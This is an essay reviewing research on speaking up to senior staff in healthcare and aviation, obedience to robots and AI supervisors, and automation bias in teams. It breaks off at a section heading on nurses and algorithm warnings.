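Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, compared two kinds of speak-up training, each lasting 150 minutes. They assigned 28 nursing students at one Korean university to virtual reality and 28 at another to small-group work on written scenarios. Self-rated speaking up improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The small-group students improved more in confidence in their clinical decisions, sense of control over safety, and everyday safety practices. Discussing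 cases with other students may have taught them more about recognizing when something is wrong, which students in the virtual reality group had to work out alone.

A review published in October 2026, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, includes a randomised trial by Stutz and colleagues in Swiss operating rooms. They taught hygiene to 54 doctors and anaesthetic nurses by simulation and to 31 by video. The simulation group liked their training much better and said they were more willing to speak up. Neither method significantly improved psychological safety, so people can enjoy a course and intend to speak up without expecting their colleagues to treat them any differently.

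These three studies add little to the evidence from Boston and Alberta, because none of them reports how often people challenged a senior who was making a mistake.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Reviews of CRM courses report more favorable results. They often use an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average trained person scores higher than about 58 percent of untrained people, and a d of 1 means she scores higher than about 84 percent.

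*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies of acute medical care and found large effects on knowledge (d = 1.05) and behaviour (d = 1.25) but a small effect on attitudes (d = 0.22). Taken at face value, the behaviour figure would put the average trained person ahead of nearly nine in ten untrained people.

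That finding is hard to reconcile with Raemer's null result, but the two concern different things. "Behaviour" in a CRM study includes briefing, sharing out tasks, repeating instructions back and many other things that nobody is afraid to do. A team can improve a great deal at all of these while its most junior member still cannot tell the surgeon to stop. O'Dea and colleagues also found too little evidence to support any long-term effect, and called for better research designs and more standardised measures.

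In an earlier review, *Does crew resource management training work?*, Salas and colleagues (2006) examined 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. They found that trainees generally liked the courses, but results for learning and behaviour were mixed.

Reviews restricted to speaking up come closer to the individual trials. O'Donovan and McAuliffe found 14 interventions in healthcare, with inconsistent results and few objective measures. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) was more positive. Across 11 studies, training significantly improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour, but not their attitudes or confidence. If that holds up, nurses can learn to use a script without becoming more confident, which would support the use of protocols. Courses with structured content, several teaching methods and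 enough time were the most effective.

In *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021) reviewed 34 studies to find out why programmes succeed or fail. They traced the outcome to psychological safety and to the relationships between ranks, professions and cultures in the workplace. They concluded that an existing hierarchy can defeat a well-designed programme. For example, a surgeon may still react badly when a nurse trained to speak up raises a concern.

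Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, read existing reviews as showing modest, uneven gains that are hard to sustain, and question whether speaking up is a single teachable skill. Their interviews with 17 health professionals in Dubai suggest that people judge whether an objection is legitimate by quite different standards, such as loyalty, conscience or correct procedure. The idea that voicing a concern could destroy one's career was most prominent among residents. A sample of 17 volunteers can't establish how common each view is, but a phrase like "this is a safety issue" may well suit some of these views better than others.

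### Deaths in surgery

Hospitals care about challenges mainly because they might save patients, but O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to support an effect of CRM training on clinical outcomes. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Among the programmes that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, one was followed by fewer near misses and serious events that needed investigation, and another by more reports of unprofessional behaviour. Both changes could indicate success, because training may reduce the number of problems and increase the share that people report.

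The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010). The US Department of Veterans Affairs was introducing team training at its hospitals in stages. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. The study compared 74 hospitals that had begun the training with 34 that had not, using about 182,000 operations between 2006 and 2008.

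Deaths fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and by 7 percent in the others. Hospitals that had been in the programme longer also had larger reductions, as one would expect if the training worked.

Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the early stages, and those that went first may have had keener managers or other improvements under way. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, about 17 per 1,000 operations a year against 15 in the others, and both groups finished at about 14. Unusually high death rates tend to fall without any intervention because they are partly due to chance, and hospitals with more avoidable deaths have more room to improve. Neily and colleagues still found a larger decline with training after adjusting for differences between hospitals, but they could adjust only for differences that had been measured.

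Even if the programme saved lives, juniors challenging seniors may not have been the reason. A team can learn from a briefing that the blood has not arrived, for example, and nobody has to contradict the surgeon. The programme also included a year of follow-up coaching, and the study did not count how often a junior stopped a senior. The study is therefore good evidence for the programme as a whole, but only weak evidence for the part that concerns authority.

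### Why safer airlines do not settle the matter

Flying has become far safer since airlines adopted CRM, as advocates of CRM in hospitals often point out. But airline accident rates were already falling before United set up its course in 1981. Airliners later gained better terrain warnings, collision-avoidance systems and windshear detectors, while engines became more reliable, simulators more realistic and weather forecasts more accurate. Each of these changes can prevent an accident whether or not the first officer speaks up.

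There is also no good comparison group. CRM spread through the large airlines over the same years as the new equipment, and American regulators made it compulsory for those airlines in the 1990s. Airlines that adopted it late differed from the early ones in their fleets, routes and regulators.

A trial large enough to show whether training prevents major accidents would be almost impossible. If untrained crews had one major accident per million flights and training halved that rate, each group would need nearly 50 million flights, about a year of airline traffic worldwide, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting even so large a benefit. Salas and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether CRM had made organisations safer, and listed access to data among the field's main needs.

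### Training seniors to listen

Most of these trials trained only the person who speaks up. In the simulations, the scripted senior usually ignores trained and untrained students in the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes two of the three things a protocol is supposed to do, because the senior neither recognises the agreed phrase nor has to answer it. Such trials can show whether a course makes juniors speak, but not what happens when a whole department, including its surgeons, agrees on what "I'm uncomfortable" means.

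Long, Jowsey and colleagues (2020) interviewed 79 fully qualified surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and anaesthetic technicians in New Zealand about being challenged. *The flip side of speaking up* divides a challenge into three phases. First, the speaker delivers a message with a certain content and tone. The listener then interprets it, influenced by whether she thinks of herself as fallible, what she thinks a leader should be, whether she respects the speaker, and whether she understands how hard it was to speak up. Finally, she responds, and her response affects the speaker, the patient and everyone else watching in the room.

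A protocol for juniors mostly affects how they raise a concern, and has less effect on how seniors respond. A surgeon who believes that good leaders do not need correcting may take even perfectly worded advocacy with inquiry as an insult. If she snaps at a trainee who raises a concern about the bile duct, both the trainee and the nurses who hear it may keep quiet the next time they are worried.

Teaching surgeons to stop and answer trainees' doubts also has a practical advantage. Trainees move on every few months, and each new group needs the course, while a surgeon may stay for twenty years and hear doubts from hundreds of trainees. Training one surgeon would benefit all of them, including those who only hint at their concerns.

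There is little direct evidence, but it is encouraging. In one intervention that O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe, nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses also discussed the barriers and made action plans. Their scores for speaking up, from surveys and lists of their own behaviour, improved significantly, while a comparison group's did not change.

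ENTtoday (2017) reports a larger change, this time in how often surgical residents told the senior doctor in charge about critical events. Department chiefs made clear that they expected senior doctors to take residents' calls and not to belittle anyone for calling. The share of critical events that residents did not report to a senior doctor fell from 33 percent to 2 percent, and weekend communication gaps almost disappeared. These instructions were one part of a broader intervention, and telling a senior doctor that a patient is getting worse is easier than telling her that she is wrong. Still, no course for juniors in the trials above had an effect close to that size, and this intervention also gave instructions to the senior doctors.

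Nobody appears to have tested training for listeners as rigorously as Raemer's group tested it for speakers. *Creating psychological safety in healthcare teams*, a project description from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA), builds on the interviews by Long and colleagues and describes a future randomised trial in which senior staff would reflect critically on their own reactions. The planned measures are staff well-being and staff perceptions of psychological safety and the safety climate. A more telling measure would be how often trained surgeons stop when a trainee's objection is right and continue when it is wrong.

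## Experiments comparing obedience to machines and to people

To find out how much authority remains when a machine replaces a person, researchers keep an order or a piece of advice as similar as they can and change who or what gives it. A surgeon in a simulated operation has rank, a reputation and the power to make a trainee's life unpleasant. A computer program lacks that power, though people may think it knows more than the surgeon does.

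Some of these experiments test whether people will do something they dislike because a machine tells them to, and others test whether people will believe a wrong answer because a machine gave it. Obeying an unwelcome order is much closer to what a co-pilot does when afraid to challenge a captain, because the co-pilot may be sure the captain is wrong and still obey. A nurse who believes a wrong risk score doesn't privately disagree with it, and most software that advises people at work resembles the risk score.

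### Renaming files for a robot

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a University of Manitoba study, compared a human experimenter with a robot. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in *Can robots be managers, too?*, published by the World Economic Forum. Participants changed the extensions of computer files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The session lasted up to 80 minutes, and participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time.

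Anyone who tried to leave heard increasingly firm replies, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The researchers modelled these replies on the ones used in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, for the other half. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot, but participants were told it was "highly advanced in artificial intelligence."

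Twelve of 14 participants (86 percent) carried on for the full 80 minutes with the human, compared with 6 of 13 (46 percent) with the robot. With so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 65 percentage points. The human had more authority, but nearly half the participants obeyed a toddler-sized robot that could do nothing to them if they left. Many argued with it first, proposing compromises or pointing out that they were allowed to go.

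The robot's shape does not seem to explain why people obeyed it less. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, added other machines to the comparison. Thirty-eight percent of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot to the end, and 50 percent obeyed a computer server with lights and sounds. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body or of how independently it seemed to act, and suggested that its perceived authority might matter more.

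Researchers at SWPS University in Poland later repeated the task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, and found a smaller gap. The university's *When robot becomes boss* gives obedience rates of 63 percent for the robot and 75 percent for a human. The figures come from a 2025 paper by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid robot supervision*. The university describes one experiment with two randomly assigned groups, so the rates appear to cover only file renaming, not the team's earlier work with electric shocks.

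People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed an average of 224 files, against 355 for the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file, against 23. The robot averages can't simply be multiplied, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take five hours. The 82 seconds is probably an average of each person's own average, which a few people who had almost stopped working would raise sharply. People can stay to the end and still resist a supervisor by working slowly, so counting who stayed does not capture all resistance.

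*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) measured how long people obeyed a human or robot coach. Participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles until they wanted to stop, and the coach then urged them to keep practising. The human coach followed the same script as the robots and ignored any question the script did not cover. Students complied with her for about 21 minutes on average and with the robots for less than 10. The researchers repeated the experiment with military cadets, who live under a strict chain of command. The cadets complied with the human for about six minutes longer than the students had, but with the robots for hardly any longer.

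### Electric shocks and other unpleasant orders

In the Polish team's version of Milgram's experiment, people obeyed a robot as often as they obeyed a professor. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor instructed 20 people, and a robot another 20, to press a series of ten buttons that seemed to give someone in the next room increasingly strong shocks. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90 percent of each group pressed every button. Two people in each group refused to continue. With the professor, one refused at the seventh button and one at the ninth, while with the robot both refused at the eighth.

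| Task | Measure | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, Manitoba | Stayed 80 minutes | 86% | 46% (Nao) |
| Renaming files, SWPS | Obeyed | 75% | 63% (Pepper) |
| Radar images, students | Average time complied | 21.5 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Radar images, cadets | Average time complied | 27.6 minutes | About 8 to 11 minutes |
| Electric shocks, SWPS | Pressed all ten buttons | 90% | 90% |

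An exact tie between two groups of 20 is weak evidence of equal authority, because the true obedience rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with a gap like the one in the Polish file-renaming experiment. Modern ethical rules also limit the shocks to a supposed 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed at higher voltages.

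The tasks also differ in length, which may matter. Renaming files becomes more tiresome over time, and a participant who wants to leave has to keep defying the experimenter, which is probably more embarrassing in front of a person in a lab coat than in front of a small robot. Pressing ten buttons takes little time. In another short task, Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) gave people up to 18 embarrassing instructions, such as dancing like a chicken. About 45 percent completed all of them, whether the instructor was an animated character or a human on video.

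*Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024), reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Here too, people were less likely to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they thought the AI had less of a mind. People have less reason to worry about hurting or disappointing a supervisor that seems to have no mind, or about what it will think of them, which helps explain why a machine is easier to defy.

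### The people behind the robot

After the Manitoba experiment, some participants said that the robot might have been broken, although they had kept working for it. A passage from the researchers' paper, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, suggests that people may treat a human, rather than the robot, as the real authority. On this view, the robot only passed on the wishes of the scientists who had set it up, so a participant who trusted those scientists, or did not want to spoil their study, had a reason to continue even if the robot seemed to be malfunctioning.

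If that were the main reason, people should obey a robot more readily when they know a person is operating it. Geiskkovitch and colleagues included a remote-controlled robot and found no such difference, but their groups were small enough that they could have missed one. None of the file-renaming experiments can fully separate obedience to the robot from obedience to the university, because the university had put the robot in charge. The same problem arises when a hospital tells its nurses to follow a program.

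Giving a robot a formal position does not necessarily make it more persuasive. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which the robot Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as remembering items in a sequence. Pepper was the experimenter for some volunteers, and a human was the experimenter for the others. Volunteers accepted more of Pepper's suggestions when a human was the experimenter. Among people, a senior's rank often makes it harder for juniors to object, but here the robot's higher position seems to have put people off.

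These robots also had little of the standing that AI has now. Most participants in the early 2010s had never encountered a Nao, which spoke in a childlike voice and paused for "thinking time." It had not diagnosed illnesses or written software, as current AI systems have. The 46 percent who obeyed it are therefore poor evidence of how many people would obey a current AI system that their employer had put in charge and that they had seen do difficult work. But such a system still would not get angry, so its greater standing might make people trust its orders without making them afraid to refuse.

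### The same advice under different labels

Advice is easier to study than orders, because researchers can give everyone the same advice and change only its stated source. Gaube and colleagues (2021) did this in an experiment with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice misled physicians under both labels.

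The Decoder describes an older experiment in which participants in a dice game read advice written by GPT-2, an early language model. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people behave less ethically, even when they knew an AI had written it. In the experiments by Lanz and colleagues, however, people resisted unethical instructions from an AI. One possible reason is that advice to cheat gives people an excuse to do something tempting, while an order may require them to do something they don't want to do.

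Newer studies have separated the label from the text more fully. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people read financial advice in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Some saw the correct label, some a false one, and some none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of comparison, correct labels significantly changed only one rating, how well the advice seemed to fit the situation (d = 0.40). Changing the label on expert advice made little difference. When all the advice was labeled as AI, readers still found the expert's version more readable and less misleading than the AI's, so they were responding to the text itself.

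Labels had more effect in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which asked people to judge online comments, including some with faulty arguments. Participants trusted comments labelled as written by AI less than comments credited to a person with AI assistance. The labels still influenced people who knew AI well and used it often.

Both 2026 results concern what people said about a text, not whether they would have put money into the investment or repeated the bad argument. Together with the radiologists' behaviour, they suggest that a label such as "generated by AI" can make people more critical in a questionnaire without protecting them from a wrong answer. An employer who relied on the label as a safeguard would need to check what staff do with the advice.

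### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. University students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model released in 2025. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

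In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth discussion was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the model argued that the student was wrong. For comparison, other students had no discussions and saw only a line stating the answer, under the heading "The LLM Assistant says." The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

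| | Learned correct answers, adviser had been right | Learned correct answers, adviser had been wrong | No feedback, adviser had been right | No feedback, adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more careful with an adviser that had misled them. Students who weren't told the answers trusted a consistently wrong adviser about as much as a consistently right one (the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance). Nurses and loan officers often lack such feedback too. A loan officer who turns someone down on a program's advice never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

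The bottom row comes closest to pure machine authority, since the students saw the machine's answer without any explanation. Most of them kept their own answers. The model had much more influence when it could explain its answer, which it did fluently even when it was wrong. Unlike a captain, who can get his way without giving reasons, the model got most of its influence from its explanations.

People were far easier to sway when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the final question was one that the student had answered with little confidence. When the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 89 percent of students adopted its answer, compared with 90 percent when it had been right. Most of them had good reason to be unsure, because they got only about half of the original questions right, no better than guessing. Deferring to someone who sounds knowledgeable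 is reasonable in that position, but the students could not tell that the adviser who had been wrong was unreliable.

The students also seem to have believed the answers they gave. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the final question rose from 21 percent before the discussion to 76 percent after it. Unlike the people renaming files, who objected aloud and then obeyed, the students had no objection to raise by then, so encouraging them to speak up would have achieved little.

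A fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants. People followed the model 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. This does not show that people preferred a machine as such, because the model and the humans wrote different arguments. A language model can quickly produce a more polished argument about probability than a student can.

### Wrong answers with nobody to please

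Deference caused by fear of other people should disappear when nobody would mind a disagreement. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) come close to testing this. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that an AI model was likely to get wrong, so that following its advice was usually a mistake.

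In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could ask it for advice. In the third experiment, among participants who earned no bonus for being right, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent. Average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. No superior was pressing them to agree, and they could have said "I don't know" without penalty.

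Other participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, 17 percent compared with 10 percent. But they did much worse than paid participants without AI, who got 33 percent right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, as it does above many search results. Unpaid participants declined to answer only 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent when there was no advice.

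These results count against fear as the main cause of deference to AI advice. They do not show that the AI had special authority, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person. Someone who cannot remember the colour of a turtle in an animated film might accept any confident answer. The researchers also used a fairly weak model. When they tried several stronger ones, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

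In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave correct or faulty answers to reasoning problems. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." People accepted faulty reasoning 73 percent of the time and overruled it 20 percent of the time, according to Kyle Orland in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Deferring to an adviser that is often right can still be a good policy.

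The acceptance rate makes the damage look greater than it was, because many of the people who accepted faulty advice would have got the answer wrong by themselves. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants were right about 46 percent of the time without AI, 31 percent with faulty advice and 71 percent with correct advice. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 25. On these figures, people would do worse with the assistant than without it only if it were wrong more than about 62 percent of the time.

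An employer may still care more about the 15 points than about the average. If a program helps with a hundred routine decisions but leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis in a rare emergency, the gains may not make up for the loss. People who enjoyed thinking hard about problems and people who were better at solving unfamiliar problems rejected faulty answers more often, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept them.

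### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have two names for the opposite ways people misjudge machines. "Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative, and "algorithm appreciation" is a preference for advice from an algorithm over the same advice from a person. Both occur reliably, and differences between the experiments behind the two terms help explain when to expect each.

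In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before deciding whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. After seeing it make mistakes, they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar ones. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates and then gave them advice without showing how accurate the adviser had been. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

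Whether people defer more to a machine or to a person therefore depends partly on whether they have seen the machine make errors. They expect it to be accurate at first and trust it less once they notice its mistakes. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 followed this pattern. With an adviser that was right half the time, the share who accepted its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 77 percent in the first discussion to 54 percent in the fourth, but only when the students learned the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and gain trust, but found that people started with high trust and could lose it.

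In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. A loan officer may prefer a credit score to a colleague's hunch and still prefer her own hunch to the score. Expertise also weakens the preference. Experienced forecasters in Logg's research relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, and the radiologists who gave AI advice lower ratings were the physicians who knew most about X-rays.

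Deference to a program also depends on the kind of task. Research on the machine heuristic suggests that the same nurse can trust a program's calculations but distrust its judgements about feelings.

A clinician may also find a sepsis program's false alarms much easier to recognise than its successes. If the program raises an alarm and the patient turns out to be fine, she sees the mistake within hours. If she treats a patient early after an alarm and he recovers, she can't be sure that he would have become ill without the treatment. She may therefore come to distrust a program whose alarms are worth having.

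## Studies of teams working with an automated aid

A clinician who distrusts a useful sepsis program, or trusts a faulty one, usually has colleagues who could correct her. Airlines similarly rely on two pilots in a cockpit to catch each other's mistakes. In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether a second person still helps when the mistake comes from a machine.

### A second person at the same screen

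Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a computer task that imitated parts of a pilot's job. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. An "Automated Monitoring Aid" announced most of these events on the same screen and told students which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but said the map and gauges were always right.

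In the first study, 40 students had the aid and 40 worked without it. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for six more. The aid helped overall: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events on average, compared with 84 for the others. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with only 0.18 for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

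The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that it was right about 82 percent of the time, below its actual rate of 94 percent. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This looks like the diffusion of responsibility that occurs between colleagues.

The second study added a co-pilot. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair was randomly assigned to be the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the screen and had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of instruction about it.

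| What the crew learned about the aid | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check its directions | 3.84 |
| They must check every direction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

On average, the crews followed 3.25 of six wrong directions (commission errors) and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors). Neither having a co-pilot nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion about co-pilots in the journal version of the study.

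A second person could have reduced the number of missed events a great deal. The average of 1.85 missed events is 31 percent of the six. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, and always told each other what they saw, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six events. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected so large an improvement, though it might not have detected a small one.

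### Silence or inattention?

Fear of a superior cannot easily explain why the co-pilots were so little help. Both crew members were students randomly assigned to their roles, and neither could affect the other's career. Pairs had almost no authority gradient to keep the co-pilot quiet, yet they let through about as many machine errors as people working alone. Real first officers might do worse because they would also have a captain to worry about, or better because they have years of training in monitoring.

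The researchers counted pilots' button presses, so they could not tell whether a co-pilot saw the problem and kept quiet or was busy with arithmetic, such as multiplying 47 by 36. The arithmetic probably mattered, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and a co-pilot could miss the whole event while working on one problem. Airline pilots face a milder version of this conflict when they have to monitor while doing other tasks.

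Sharing the work may also have made each person less careful. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three, watching a screen for brief flashes, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A pilot with a co-pilot and an automated aid has two reasons to believe that the gauges are already being monitored.

In a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, pilots flying a simulation in crews of two also made automation errors. This makes it less likely that the problem was limited to students. But the study had no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

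Skitka then ran three questionnaire studies to find out whether people fail to look at the gauges or look at them and trust the aid more. Participants read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor. The questionnaire stated how reliable each source was, for example 80 percent for the computer and 99 percent for the gauges. People showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they followed the more reliable source. In the other two, they also leaned towards whichever source indicated a need to act, particularly when doing nothing could be dangerous.

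Skitka concluded that the students in the simulated cockpit had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from a questionnaire that showed people both readings when they had plenty of time and were not flying. If she is right, most co-pilots had no objection to raise, and assertiveness training would not have helped them. The aid in her experiments gave no reasons for its advice. A current language model can produce arguments for a wrong answer, and in the experiments with GPT-4.5 such arguments changed the minds of people who had started with the right one.

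### Training people about automation bias

The crews that made the fewest commission errors had learned what automation bias is. The researchers explained both kinds of error and taught the crews to avoid them by checking every direction and by watching the instruments even when the aid announced nothing. These crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong directions, about a third fewer than crews with the normal instructions.

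Skitka reports that this training also worked better than only ordering people to check, but her figures support that less well. With 32 crews in each group and the standard deviations she gives, the gap between 2.59 and 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be chance. The published test statistic, F(2, 72) = 12.80, is more than three times what those means and standard deviations imply. The combination of explaining the bias and ordering people to check probably helped, but it is unclear how much the explanation added.

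The training had no effect on omission errors. One likely reason is that a trained person can check a wrong direction, but when the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds her to look. She would have to keep scanning the instruments while also steering. The same difficulty affected the Alberta students who had learned phrases for raising a concern but never noticed the doctor's dirty gloves. Teaching nurses about automation bias might therefore lead them to question more of a program's alarms without helping them find more of the patients it has missed.

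Skitka also doesn't report whether the trained crews ignored more of the aid's correct directions. A crew that had come to distrust every message would also follow fewer wrong directions, but it would miss events that the aid had announced correctly.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested another remedy, accountability, in *Automation Bias* (1998). They had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated trips with automation failures, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. Varying accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and made fewer errors.

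This result is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers found it only when they went back through the data. A careful pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. Still, the result suggests that an airline can't make pilots feel responsible just by announcing that they will have to answer for their decisions.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected information that had never appeared. Researchers who ask people after an error whether they looked at the gauges may therefore get sincere but false answers. Recording where people look, or stopping the simulation to ask what the gauges show, would be more reliable.

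### Using a ventilator to contradict a colleague

In the NASA studies, crews had to notice the machine's errors. Bienefeld and colleagues instead gave intensive-care teams a machine whose information could help team members correct one another during simulated emergencies. The 180 doctors and nurses worked in 45 teams of four, whose members had not been on a team together before. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a heart attack, multiple injuries including a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

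The machine was a ventilator that continuously adjusts breathing support based on measurements such as the patient's oxygen levels and lung condition. Everyone had used it for at least six months. Staff consulted it by opening pages on its screen and looking for patterns in the data. The researchers treated it as an AI team member, but in these scenes it served more as a very good gauge than as a colleague offering an opinion.

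The researchers coded 9,850 events from video and looked at which events directly followed which others. "Speaking up" meant voicing a doubt or contradicting what another team member was saying or doing. In one example, a clinician rejected the idea that fluid was pressing on the patient's heart, pointing to the breathing pattern on the ventilator and to faint sounds from the right lung.

The table gives z-values, which measure how far the number of times one event directly followed another differs from the number expected by chance. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant. The researchers split the teams at the median of a clinical score for diagnosis and treatment.

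| What came just before speaking up | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague for information | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people contradicted a colleague much more often than expected right after consulting the ventilator, and less often than expected after asking a colleague for information. The study did not test whether anyone would contradict the ventilator, so it is not evidence that clinicians find machines easy to challenge.

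The better teams more often spoke up right after consulting the ventilator. They did not consult it more often than the other teams (about 16 times per 20 minutes, against 19), and they did not speak up significantly more often overall.

The pattern fits Bienefeld and colleagues' suggestion that speaking on behalf of an AI is socially easier, but nobody measured how comfortable the staff felt, and the design was observational. A doctor who already doubts the diagnosis may check the ventilator for support before saying so. Clinicians who are good at reading ventilator data may also be good at diagnosis, which would explain both the objections and the higher scores.

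The result for colleagues may have a more ordinary explanation. Someone who asks a colleague when the patient's heart slowed down usually gets an answer and often asks another question, so an objection is less likely to come next. Glances at ordinary monitors, which the researchers coded separately, would make a fairer comparison. If people also spoke up more after looking at a plain heart monitor, the effect would come from having evidence, regardless of the type of machine that supplied it.

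The researchers also pooled events from all the teams in each half, so a few talkative teams could account for much of the pattern. They see a risk in the practice they hope to encourage, because staff who get used to speaking up only when a machine's output supports them may stop voicing doubts that are equally good but lack that support.

### Nurses who phoned doctors with an algorithm's warnings

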